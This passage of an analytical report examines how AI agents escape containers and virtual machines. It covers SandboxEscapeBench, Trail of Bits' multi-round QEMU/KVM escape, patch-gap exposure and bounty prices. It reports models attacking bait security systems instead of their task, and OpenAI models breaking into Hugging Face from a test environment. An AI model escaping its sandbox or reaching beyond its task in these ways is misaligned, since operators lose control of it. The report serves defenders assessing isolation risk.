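Agents could also share what they learn. If one identifies the weakness, it can tell the others, much as the researchers gave models hints. But hints did little for GPT-5 when it had a large budget. Marchand and colleagues suggest that it learned useful things about the system while exploring unaided, and that a hint may have narrowed its search too soon. If so, agents that share everything early may lose some of the variety that makes parallel attempts worthwhile.

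### Crashes and limited access

The formula also assumes that the attacker can try again after a failed attempt. This was true in SandboxEscapeBench because the researchers supplied a fresh container each time. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended in a crash, and on a real system a crash like that could end the whole attack.

The newer models usually caused such crashes early, typically about a tenth of the way through the run, so a larger token budget would not have helped. About a quarter of the crashes brought down the whole virtual machine, which an operator would easily notice. The rest affected only the container or the software managing it.

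Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, crashes the sandbox with probability *q*, and otherwise fails quietly. If the first crash ends the attack, an attacker with unlimited attempts succeeds with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). At level 4, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and crashed the sandbox in the other seven. At those rates, the chance of escape is 30% no matter how many attempts the attacker can make. With a fresh container each time, the model solved both level 4 tasks within five tries. Over the whole benchmark, ending the attack at the first crash would reduce the model's success from 100% of tasks to about 84%.

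An attacker who knows which software and settings a container uses can avoid this problem by practising on a copy. Heelan argues that agents are best suited to problems they can solve offline, where they can fail as often as necessary and then use only the finished solution. They are less suited to a live system, where one wrong action can end the attack.

An agent already confined to a company's sandbox has fewer options. It may not be able to copy its environment, and it cannot start more attempts unless the company runs it again. A company that runs the same agent thousands of times a day gives it thousands of attempts, but each run must start the search over if the agent cannot save what it learned.

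Offline practice also costs money. In Heelan's hardest scenario, the successful GPT-5.2 run cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents at once, so the exploit really cost closer to $150.

### From planted weaknesses to real containers

**SandboxEscapeBench measures what agents are capable of, not how likely they are to escape a container in use.** The researchers planted a weakness in every container, and nobody monitored the agents, so they had no need for stealth. The weaknesses were also public. In one of the unintended escapes described earlier, the model remembered where to find a default login key online. It could not have found a zero-day this way. The tests also excluded hypervisor escapes.

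The easy tasks are the most relevant to ordinary operators. AISI says configuration mistakes like those at the lowest difficulty levels readily occur in developers' tools and quickly built agent systems. The strongest models exploited them in almost every run, so the main uncertainty is how many real containers have such mistakes.

Attackers can make parallel attempts more independent by spreading them across targets. Suppose that 5% of containers have a mistake that an agent can always exploit, and that each attempt costs $1. Fifty attempts on one container have a 5% chance of success, because they all fail if the container lacks the mistake. One attempt on each of 50 unrelated containers has a 92% chance of at least one escape for the same $50. Containers built from a single template share its mistakes, so attacking 50 of them is little more likely to succeed than attacking one.

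## Long unattended attacks on virtual machines

Most successful container escapes took an agent fewer than 25 messages, because the researchers had planted a weakness that it only had to recognise. An agent in an ordinary virtual machine must instead find a usable flaw in the hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor or the host's kernel, and often has to combine several. This can take hours, and many of the ideas it tries will fail. The agent has to keep working for that long, and also recognise a dead end, go back and try something else without losing what it has learned.

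Three security companies have described attacks of this kind. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the human role in them went from close supervision to little more than restarting a frozen computer.

### A crash in VirtualBox

*Escaping the Guest* (Tokarev, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Cyera used Claude to search the part of VirtualBox that simulates a graphics card. VirtualBox is Oracle's program for running virtual machines on desktop computers.

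The researchers began with an ordinary code-scanning tool, which produced more than four million characters of warnings, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to sort them. The model went through hundreds of warnings without finding a serious flaw. It was given only fragments of the code, so it often reported a missing check that VirtualBox performed somewhere else. The researchers then had the model trace data from the guest through the program instead.

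The first important lead from the new method was also wrong. The model reported what looked like a textbook timing error, and the researchers tried hard to trigger it before learning that VirtualBox never runs the two operations at the same time. The code that ensures this is in a different file, and the model took it into account only after the researchers supplied the relevant documentation.

The second lead was a real flaw, and the researchers used it to crash VirtualBox. Tokarev explains how an attacker might also use it to run code on the host, but the researchers did not show a working escape. Oracle confirmed the flaw and told them someone else had reported it shortly before.

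The model wrote a program for testing the simulated graphics card in under 30 minutes, a job that Tokarev says would otherwise have taken three days. Tokarev still concluded that AI could not run on "autopilot", because models could reliably follow only two or three steps of reasoning, while a complete exploit might need 15 to 30.

### A dozen prompts against QEMU

That limit did not last long. *MAD Bugs*, by the security company Calif, describes a complete guest-to-host escape that Claude built in April 2026. Calif had directed Claude to attack QEMU and UTM, an app that packages QEMU for Macs.

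Calif's researchers gave Claude about a dozen one-line prompts. In the first two, they asked it to look for flaws that QEMU's developers had fixed but UTM still had, and to search QEMU for new ones. Claude wrote an exploit of about 1,500 lines that let an ordinary program in the guest run code on the host. In the demonstration, the Mac's calculator opened about 30 seconds after the guest started.

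Someone had already reported the flaw through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. QEMU's developers fixed it in a new version on 21 April but did not add the fix to the older series that UTM used. Calif could not tell whether Claude had found the flaw by itself or worked backwards from the published fix. The test is evidence that a model can discover an escape from a widely used monitor only if Claude found the flaw unaided. Otherwise, it shows that a model can turn a published fix into an attack on software that has not yet received it.

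The exploit also needed a setting that many servers have by default but UTM does not, so in that form it would not have worked against a typical UTM user.

The researchers chose the target and told Claude when a version of the exploit crashed. According to Calif, they never pointed it to a solution when a defence blocked the exploit. Claude changed its approach several times and devised one technique that Calif had not seen in any published attack on QEMU. Calif does not say how long the work took or how much it cost.

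### Three rounds against QEMU and KVM

In August 2026, an engineer at Trail of Bits, which had competed in both DARPA contests, let an agent work with almost no supervision. The company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes the test, which used GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work that was not yet generally available. The host was the engineer's own development computer, running Debian 12, an older Linux release. The guest ran on QEMU and KVM, which the engineer normally used to confine untrusted software.

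The engineer told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and had to break out of the virtual machine and read a file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the guest and had to keep a log of its findings. After each round, the engineer updated the software and set the task again. A separate attempt used Firecracker instead of QEMU.

| Target | State of the host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
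|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU/KVM, round 1 | missing some updates | one disclosed a few weeks earlier | host froze after about an hour |
| QEMU/KVM, round 2 | all of Debian 12's updates | two with fixes that had not reached Debian 12 | escape |
| QEMU/KVM, round 3 | newest QEMU and networking library, Debian's kernel | three zero-days and one with a fix that had not reached Debian's kernel | escape after about 12 hours |
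| Firecracker | not stated | several in the kernel, all with fixes in the newest version | host froze, no escape |

**The agent completed only two of the three escapes that Trail of Bits counts.** In the first round, it found that the host had a recently disclosed flaw with no public exploit, and it wrote one. The exploit froze the computer before the agent could read the file. The engineer had "no doubt" that more revision would have fixed the exploit, which is plausible, but the agent had not yet crossed the boundary. A freeze would still matter to a cloud provider, because it would stop every customer's virtual machine on that host.

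The second round depended on a library that handles networking for virtual machines. One of its two flaws was publicly known, and its developers had fixed the other without labelling it a security problem. The engineer relied on the machine for isolation but had never heard of the library before the agent used it to escape.

For the third round, the engineer downloaded the newest source code of QEMU and the library and built QEMU with only the necessary features. The agent could no longer rely on old flaws in either one.

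### Twelve hours and two dead ends

The agent first examined the host services that the guest could reach and found a printing service with a known flaw. It could partly exploit the flaw, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program may use, blocked access to the file it needed.

It then found that the engineer had switched off the host's protections against processor flaws, and it tried to read the host's memory through those flaws, but the results were too unreliable to use. It next examined the source code of the kernel, QEMU and their supporting libraries, and slowly assembled a chain of four flaws that worked reliably.

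The agent also found four flaws that it did not use in the final chain. Six of the eight flaws it found had no fix at the time. The engineer's precautions blocked some of them. The agent could not reach one flaw because the guest had no display, and AppArmor had already stopped the attack on the printing service. Each precaution blocked one route, but the agent had enough time to look for others.

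A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software around it periodically condenses the record of earlier work. This happened several times with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which also handed parts of the job to many subagents, copies of the model that each work on a smaller task. The engineer did nothing special to keep it going. GPT-5.2 had often given up on the container tasks after 20 or 30 commands. The log was meant for the engineer, but it probably also helped the agent resume after a crash.

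During the attacks, the engineer mainly restarted the computer by hand when the agent froze it. Between rounds, the engineer updated the software and rebuilt QEMU. These tasks require Linux experience but not knowledge of how to break a hypervisor, so the test is direct evidence against the scarce-skill premise.

### How far the test conditions helped

Debian 12 probably made the largest difference. Its maintainers favour stability over new versions, and some fixes had not reached it at all, including those for both flaws in the second round. The problem remained in the third round because the engineer replaced QEMU and the library but kept Debian's kernel. One of the four flaws in the final chain was already fixed in the newest kernel, but Debian had not adopted the fix because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security issue.

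On a host with the newest kernel, that chain would have lacked one of the flaws it needed. The agent might have found a replacement, given how many other flaws it found, but Trail of Bits did not test a fully updated QEMU host.

The missing processor protections mattered less than they might seem to. They gave the agent an extra route to try, but that route failed and the final exploit chain did not depend on it.

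The engineer ran the agent on the host with a remote connection into the guest, because escape attempts were likely to crash the guest. From the host, the agent could cheat by opening the file directly, but the engineer accepted this risk because someone could inspect the finished exploit afterwards. Even without cheating, the agent may have learned the host's exact software and settings more easily than it would have from inside the guest.

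Nobody was monitoring the host for attacks. On someone else's server, the first freeze would probably have drawn attention and might have ended the attempt. As with containers, an attacker who can practise on a copy avoids most of this risk.

The biggest weakness in this evidence is the small number of trials. One engineer tested one model on one computer, and each round was a different task. The results could have come from a model that escapes every time or from a lucky run by a model that usually fails. The expected cost per escape could therefore be many times the cost of the runs that Trail of Bits observed, which the company does not report.

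### The failure against Firecracker

The agent froze the host through flaws in the Linux kernel, but it could not break out of Firecracker to run code on the host or read the file. The newest kernel fixed all of those flaws, so an operator who kept the kernel current would have been safe from them.

This result deserves as much weight as the two escapes. The agent was the same and the virtual machine still ran on KVM, so the main difference was the virtual machine monitor. Half of the flaws in the successful four-part chain were in QEMU or the networking library, and Firecracker uses neither. The agent could still reach flaws in the kernel, as the freezes show, but it did not find enough other weaknesses to build an escape. One would expect a smaller attack surface to have this effect, because a chained attack fails if any of the flaws it needs is missing.

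Like the successes, the failure to escape Firecracker is weak evidence because it comes from a single trial. If the agent had a 10% chance of escaping on each attempt, a single attempt would still fail 90% of the time. Trail of Bits does not say how long this attempt lasted. The engineer thought the agent might have succeeded with more time, but called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target".

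Firecracker's small monitor does not shrink the host's kernel. iTnews reports in *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* that researchers escaped Firecracker through a flaw in the host's kernel. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the people who discovered the flaw found it in three days with an automated research system.

### Newer models

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes tests of a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, led by human experts. The model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host when someone opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI doesn't name a hypervisor among the targets, or say how many attempts failed or what the successful ones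 cost.

The security company Irregular tested the same model on current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

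GPT-6 Astra did better on the "Hard" objectives than on the "Medium" ones, so predicted difficulty was unreliable, as it was in the container tests.

Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict OpenAI's results. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's experts directed the work, and the two companies may also define "hardened" differently. Irregular's browser example was not a sandbox escape, because the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox. Its other two examples involve a database and a mobile phone. Neither company's results show how GPT-6 Astra would perform against QEMU, let alone Firecracker.

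OpenAI measured whether its models would attack the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added security infrastructure as bait, which the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the bait systems in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried, so the tests don't show whether it could have succeeded.

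### A network attack that took 15 hours

Trail of Bits gives no success rate or price for its long runs. AISI has published both for a different kind of target. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network, without human help. **The target was a network, not a hypervisor.**

AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had planted a way in for the models to find, but it did not plant one this time.

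| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than a single escape. They would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%, the lower end of a standard 95% interval.

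GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have scored zero. Tests with short time limits, such as ExploitGym's standard limit of two hours, can therefore miss an ability altogether.

For the same reason, a time limit can be a useful defence. Trail of Bits recommends restricting how long an agent may run and giving it a fresh environment for each use. This would interrupt a 12-hour search, unless the agent could save its notes and continue from them the next day. The limit would also need regular revision, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra did.

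Long runs seem to help only a model that can already make progress. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, from the same generation, escaped a QEMU virtual machine twice. If the two models have similar abilities, the virtual machine was an easier target than Zero Energy, and the Astra models would probably do better against it than GPT-5.6-Cyber did.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models also benefited from the absence of a security team and from a setup error that gave them a head start. A network has many computers, accounts and services, and a mistake in any of them may provide the next step. A hypervisor such as Firecracker offers far fewer openings, so a high success rate against networks does not imply a high one against Firecracker.

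The prices are easier to apply to other attacks because they depend mainly on how long a model runs. For both Astra models, the median cost divided by the median time is between $10 and $11 an hour. At that rate, the 12-hour attack on QEMU would have cost about $130.

This is only a rough guess, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is a different model, it used many subagents, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra needs far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar work. Even if the attack really cost ten times as much and only one such run in ten succeeded, the expected cost would be about $13,000 per escape, less than a twentieth of the $300,000 that the hypothetical team of specialists spent. The estimate applies to a QEMU host with an older kernel. There is no successful run against Firecracker from which to estimate a cost.

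### Routes around the hypervisor

Some agents have escaped without defeating the isolation software. *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the only permitted way out of their test environment was an internal service for downloading software packages, which had an unknown flaw. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later (Fortune, 2026). In the same month, researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the guest's Linux system to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. That flaw alone would not defeat the Mac's hypervisor, so the agent probably reached the host through folders shared between the guest and the host. The researchers' advice to restrict folder access fits that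 explanation. A stronger hypervisor would have made little difference in either case. By the cheapest-route rule, paying for one makes an attack more expensive only after the operator has secured the network connections, shared folders and passwords that the agent can already use.

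## The time between a fix and an attack on it

Both virtual machine escapes in Trail of Bits' test used at least one flaw that developers had already fixed. Debian had not passed those fixes on to its users, so the host was still vulnerable. Security engineers use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix becoming public and reaching the machines that need it. Operators could tolerate a gap of a few weeks when attackers took about as long to turn a fix into an exploit.

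### From a bug report to a restarted host

A flaw in open-source isolation software usually goes through six steps:

1. Someone finds it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers.
3. The maintainers fix it in the project's public source code.
4. A distributor, such as Debian or Red Hat, packages the fix as an update.
5. The operator installs the update.
6. The operator restarts whatever is still running the old code. For a kernel flaw, that normally means the whole host.

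The patch gap runs from the third step to the sixth. During that time, anyone can compare the code before and after the fix, which is known as patch diffing. An attacker can then study the few lines that changed instead of searching millions. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that this work used to be slow and specialised, which gave defenders time to distribute updates.

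Operators are often slow to complete the last step on hypervisor hosts. Restarting a host stops every guest on it, so the operator first has to arrange an interruption with the customers or move their guests elsewhere. Moving them takes spare machines, and some guests are hard to move because they depend on particular hardware. With QEMU, each guest has its own QEMU process, which keeps running the old code after the operator installs a new version. The guest remains exposed until it restarts or moves to a new process.

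Sometimes a fix never gets past the third step. Distributions that favour stability copy only selected fixes into their older versions, and they may overlook one that nobody has labelled as a security fix. Trail of Bits' agent exploited two flaws left unfixed in this way. A missing label used to give users some protection, because an attacker had to find the important change among thousands of routine ones. An agent can read them all, so a missing label now probably hides the fix from distributors more than from attackers.

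### How faster exploits create exposure

Suppose developers publish a fix on day 0, an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit from it, and the operator finishes updating the host on day *P*. The host is exposed for *P* − *E* days, or not at all if *E* is at least *P*.

If the operator updates on day 21, the host is never exposed to an exploit that takes 30 days, but it is exposed for 20 days to one that takes a day. A fall in exploit time from 60 days to 30 would have made no difference to this host. With a one-day exploit, nearly all the exposure depends on how soon the operator updates. Updating on day 4 would reduce it to three days.

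Exposure also depends on how often exploitable flaws appear. If developers fix one every 30 days and each leaves the host exposed for 20 days, the host is exposed two-thirds of the time. If they fix one every 10 days, the periods overlap and the host is always exposed. Updating on day 4 after each fix would reduce that to three days in ten. This matters most when the Linux kernel is the boundary, because OpenAI's system confirmed 948 exploitable flaws there in a single run.

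The calculation assumes that one fix gives the attacker everything needed for a working exploit. If the attack also needs a zero-day, the target is exposed only while the attacker has one.

### Exploits built from fixes in the laboratory

Before agents, exploit development commonly took weeks. A 2017 RAND study, cited in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), found that professionals needed a median of 22 days to build an exploit for a zero-day. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, cited by Xiao and colleagues, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals in England in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it.

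Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on N-days when it announced the model in April 2026. Its researchers gave the model a list of 100 memory errors in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025, and asked it to select those it might be able to exploit. It chose 40, and the researchers then asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, using additional flaws if necessary. More than half of these attempts succeeded without further human help, so the model exploited at least 21 of the 100 flaws.

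Anthropic described two of the exploits in detail. The harder one, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers picked the two that best demonstrated the model's abilities, so these figures are not averages. Both exploits also required an administrative networking privilege that most hardened machines don't grant, so a well-configured container might have blocked them.

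A more general problem is that the flaws were old enough for the model to have learned about them in training, and in a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting them. Anthropic doubts that this explains the results, because the model had also written equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days.

Xiao and colleagues removed most of that doubt in June by testing models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models received the compiled program before and after each fix, a machine-made reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's public notice, but no source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws and gained full control with eight. Claude Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes but never gained full control. Keeping source code secret therefore gives less protection against patch diffing than it used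 to, though only the strongest model gained full control.

The same experiment suggests that operators take a risk when they use a vendor's predictions to decide what to update first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

Xiao and colleagues also tested fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, running the engine without the rest of the browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) attacked the complete browser with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. They used only information available when each version came out. The finished attack was a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer.

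| Target | Model | Attempted | Working exploits | Time | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Mythos Preview | 40 flaws, chosen from 100 | more than 20 | under a day for one example | under $2,000 for one example |
| Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 21 fixes | 8 | hours | about $2,000 |
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Mythos Preview | 18 fixes | 8 | first in under an hour, all in about 12 hours | – |
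| Complete Firefox browser | GLM 5.3 | 6 releases | 6 | 12 to 48 hours | about $1,000 |

Users wait much longer for updates. The fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine were public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating companies' computers, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11.

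The attacks on the complete browser were more complicated than their price suggests. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. Published fixes alone were also not enough to break the most recent versions, because the attacks needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. The published fixes supplied a new first flaw for each release, while the second remained usable until Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome cost about $100,000, and all failed.

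GLM 5.3 matters because anyone can download it. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it performs as well on security tasks as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year after seeing a restricted model's results before anyone can download a model that performs as well.

For hypervisors, the nearest laboratory evidence is GPT-5.6-Cyber's exploit for a newly disclosed KVM flaw, which froze the host without completing an escape.

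### Attacks on real systems

A laboratory model needs only a working exploit. A real attacker also has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The longest record of how quickly real attackers act comes from Mandiant, whose figures Ezra and Zhang collected:

| Period | Average days from disclosure to attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020–21 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
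| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 |

A negative number means attacks came before disclosure on average. Ezra and Zhang, writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledge that this happened before AI agents were in use. State groups and ransomware gangs were already attacking internet-facing equipment before fixes came out. The latest figure also predates the strongest models, since Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) is based on investigations from 2025.

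These averages are a poor measure of the patch gap because they include attacks made before disclosure, when attackers could not have learned from the public fix. They also cover only flaws that someone attacked, and Ezra and Zhang found that only about 6% of published flaws are ever seen in attacks. That share may grow if exploits become cheaper. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

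Evidence that AI is responsible for some of the speed comes from 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* concluded in September that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. The best-documented case is an attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes how an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI on 31 August to write exploits for two flaws and test them on a private copy of the software. The campaign reached 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries.

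According to Ezra and Zhang, the two flaws had been public for four days. The agents went from an empty workspace to their first real victim in under four hours, using a cheap open-weight model. When the main attack began the next morning, it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An operator who took a week to update would have been too late.

Other attackers have automated the study of fixes. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the framework was used against real targets. Both articles cover Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November.

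None of these cases is known to involve an attacker escaping a sandbox through a recently fixed flaw. GreyNoise had seen the PaperCut attacker's internet address used since July against several other products, including Proxmox VE, a system for running virtual machines. Those attacks came from the internet, not from inside a virtual machine. The real attacks confirm the speed seen in laboratories, but for software that is easier to reach than a hypervisor.

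### The 90-day deadline

Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, follows a version of this rule that Willis (2025) calls "90+30". If the maintainers fix the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can update. The deadline is meant to pressure slow maintainers, and keeping the details secret helps protect users in the meantime.

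That protection depends on nobody else finding the flaw during the 90 days. Researchers at Cyera and Calif and the intern at STAR Labs all worked with AI on flaws that someone else had already reported. In May 2026, The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described a secrecy agreement that lasted only hours because outsiders had independently found and published the same type of flaw. No Linux distribution had a fix ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

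Even a vague leak can be enough to find an exploit before the fix is public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents did so "just by knowing roughly what it was about". In the earlier calculation, a leak can make *E* negative. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit two leaked PHP flaws reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. A server updated 21 days after the fix would have been exposed for 21 and a half days.

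Withholding a description of the flaw for the additional 30 days gives users little protection if a model can work out the flaw from the public fix in an hour.

According to The Decoder, a researcher named Anand proposes that vendors treat critical flaws as emergencies and that researchers insist on disclosure deadlines shorter than 90 days. Shorter deadlines would reduce the risk of someone else finding the flaw first, but many maintainers could not meet them. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Publishing the rest would have given attackers descriptions of thousands of unfixed flaws.

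Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for users, which would shorten the patch gap without rushing maintainers. A company that controls both its code and its updates can do this fairly easily. Linux developers would have to share each fix in advance with many distributors, any of which could leak it.

Under a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero announces which product is affected and when the 90 days end within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. The announcement is less specific than the hint in Schneier's example, but an agent can follow up many weak hints at little cost, so the trial is riskier than it would be if all attackers were human.

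### Faster releases and fewer restarts

Chrome's developers are trying to shorten every stage after a fix. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that an ordinary fix takes weeks to get from the public code to most users, so the team copies more serious fixes directly into the current version. In July 2026, the team was moving to a new major version every two weeks, with weekly security updates, and testing two security releases a week. Regular releases twice a week would cut the longest wait for the next one from seven days to about four, but an exploit built in hours could still be used before it arrived.

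Users then have to restart the browser. Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days, and that waiting for a restart can add substantially to the risk. Its engineers are developing "dynamic patching", which would replace the browser's background processes with updated ones while it stays open. On Macs, Chrome already restarts itself to install a waiting update if it has no open windows. Quick installation matters more when fixes are frequent, and two recent versions of Chrome contained 1,072 fixes.

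Hypervisor operators have had comparable methods for years. Live patching replaces faulty functions in a running kernel without restarting the host. Linux has supported it since 2015, and Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical supply live patches for their distributions. Because KVM is part of the kernel, a live patch can repair it too. Cloud providers can also move a running guest to an updated host, as Google Cloud does during maintenance, or pause the guest briefly while they update its host, as Azure does.

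Engineers developed these methods mainly to spare customers interruptions, but the methods also reduce the time an attacker has. However, someone has to prepare each live patch, and distributors generally do so only for serious flaws. Changes to how the kernel arranges its data are difficult to apply while it runs. A kernel live patch also does not repair QEMU, which is an ordinary program. Live patching would not have helped Trail of Bits' host either, because nobody prepares a live patch for a flaw they have not recognised as a security problem.

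### Which boundaries depend most on quick updates

**Containers** are the most exposed because the kernel they share regularly receives fixes that reveal exploitable flaws, and installing a new kernel normally requires a restart. Until the restart, strict system-call filters keep attackers from reaching some of these flaws.

**Browser sandboxes** also depend heavily on fast updates, since their code is public and a hostile page can reach a user within seconds. Their advantages over containers are that browsers update themselves and that an attacker usually needs a second flaw.

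Among virtual machines, the difference depends largely on who maintains the host. A company that runs QEMU and KVM on a stable distribution has to wait for the distributor to release a fix and then find time for a restart, and it may never receive fixes that aren't labelled as security fixes. A large cloud provider can update its own machines before it publishes a fix, so attackers can't study the fix while those machines are still vulnerable. Customers who run the same software themselves don't get that protection.

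Firecracker's monitor is small, so it should need few security fixes, but its host's kernel needs as many as any other kernel, as the freeze in Trail of Bits' test showed. An attacker escaping gVisor through its two kernels needs a usable flaw in both at the same time. If each kernel is exposed a fifth of the time and the periods are unrelated, both are exposed only 4% of the time.

Installing updates quickly doesn't directly protect against zero-days, but it can still break an exploit chain that combines them with an already fixed flaw. The agent's final attack on QEMU used such a chain.

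## What contests and bounties show about the price of an escape

People who find a zero-day can often sell it. Software makers pay bounties for reports of flaws, contests award prizes for working attacks demonstrated on stage, and brokers buy exploits to resell to governments. These payments are the closest thing to a public price for an escape. Sponsors cut what they pay for ordinary browser flaws in 2026, but the largest rewards for hypervisors stayed the same or rose, and few people tried to win them in public. If AI had made every kind of escape cheap, one would expect people to collect the largest rewards regularly and sponsors to lower them.

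### Why an unclaimed reward proves little

The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs a hacking contest called Pwn2Own. At its Berlin event in May 2026, it offered $250,000 for an escape from Microsoft's Hyper-V, and nobody tried to win it. This could mean that such an escape costs more than $250,000.

A contest prize can go unclaimed even when an escape costs much less to develop, because the developer may not receive the full payment or may have a better offer. Suppose a contest offers $100,000. Someone who develops an escape has a 70% chance of getting a place, an 80% chance that nobody else has reported the same flaw, and a 90% chance that the exploit works in the time allowed. If the escape earns nothing otherwise, it brings in $100,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about $50,000, on average. Someone who cared only about money wouldn't spend $60,000 to develop it.

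Four things weaken the inference in practice:

- **Other buyers may pay more.** The exploit broker Zerodium once offered up to $500,000 for an escape from ESXi or Hyper-V, SecurityWeek reported, which is at least twice the Pwn2Own prize for either.
- **The rules exclude some escapes.** Google's kvmCTF, a standing reward programme for the hypervisor KVM, does not accept flaws in QEMU, according to Techzine. The attack that Trail of Bits' agent built against an updated QEMU would probably have earned nothing there, because it relied partly on flaws outside KVM.
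- **Duplicates pay less.** In Berlin, a STAR Labs team received $2,500 for breaking a product with a $20,000 prize, because someone already knew the flaw and other teams had attacked the same product earlier.
- **Places run out.** The organisers test each exploit live, so a three-day contest can hold only a limited number of attempts.

The history of ESXi shows that an unclaimed prize can be misleading. Mishcon de Reya's *VMware ESXi zero-day exploits* (2026) describes a toolkit for escaping ESXi that the security company Huntress discovered in December 2025. The toolkit's timestamps go back to February 2024, but nobody exploited ESXi at Pwn2Own until May 2025. Attackers therefore seem to have been working on an escape, and may have had one, more than a year before anyone demonstrated one at the contest.

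A claimed reward is better evidence of what an escape costs than an unclaimed one. The winner presumably expected to spend less than the prize, but may have accepted a loss for the publicity or had an employer pay for the work.

### Isolation targets at Pwn2Own in 2025 and 2026

Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, gives that year's prizes. The 2025 prizes come from the Zero Day Initiative's rules.

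| Target | 2025 prize | 2026 prize | Attempts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-V Client | $250,000 | $250,000 | none |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000 | $150,000, plus a $50,000 add-on | one success, one failure |
| KVM | not a virtualization target | $50,000, plus a $50,000 add-on | none |
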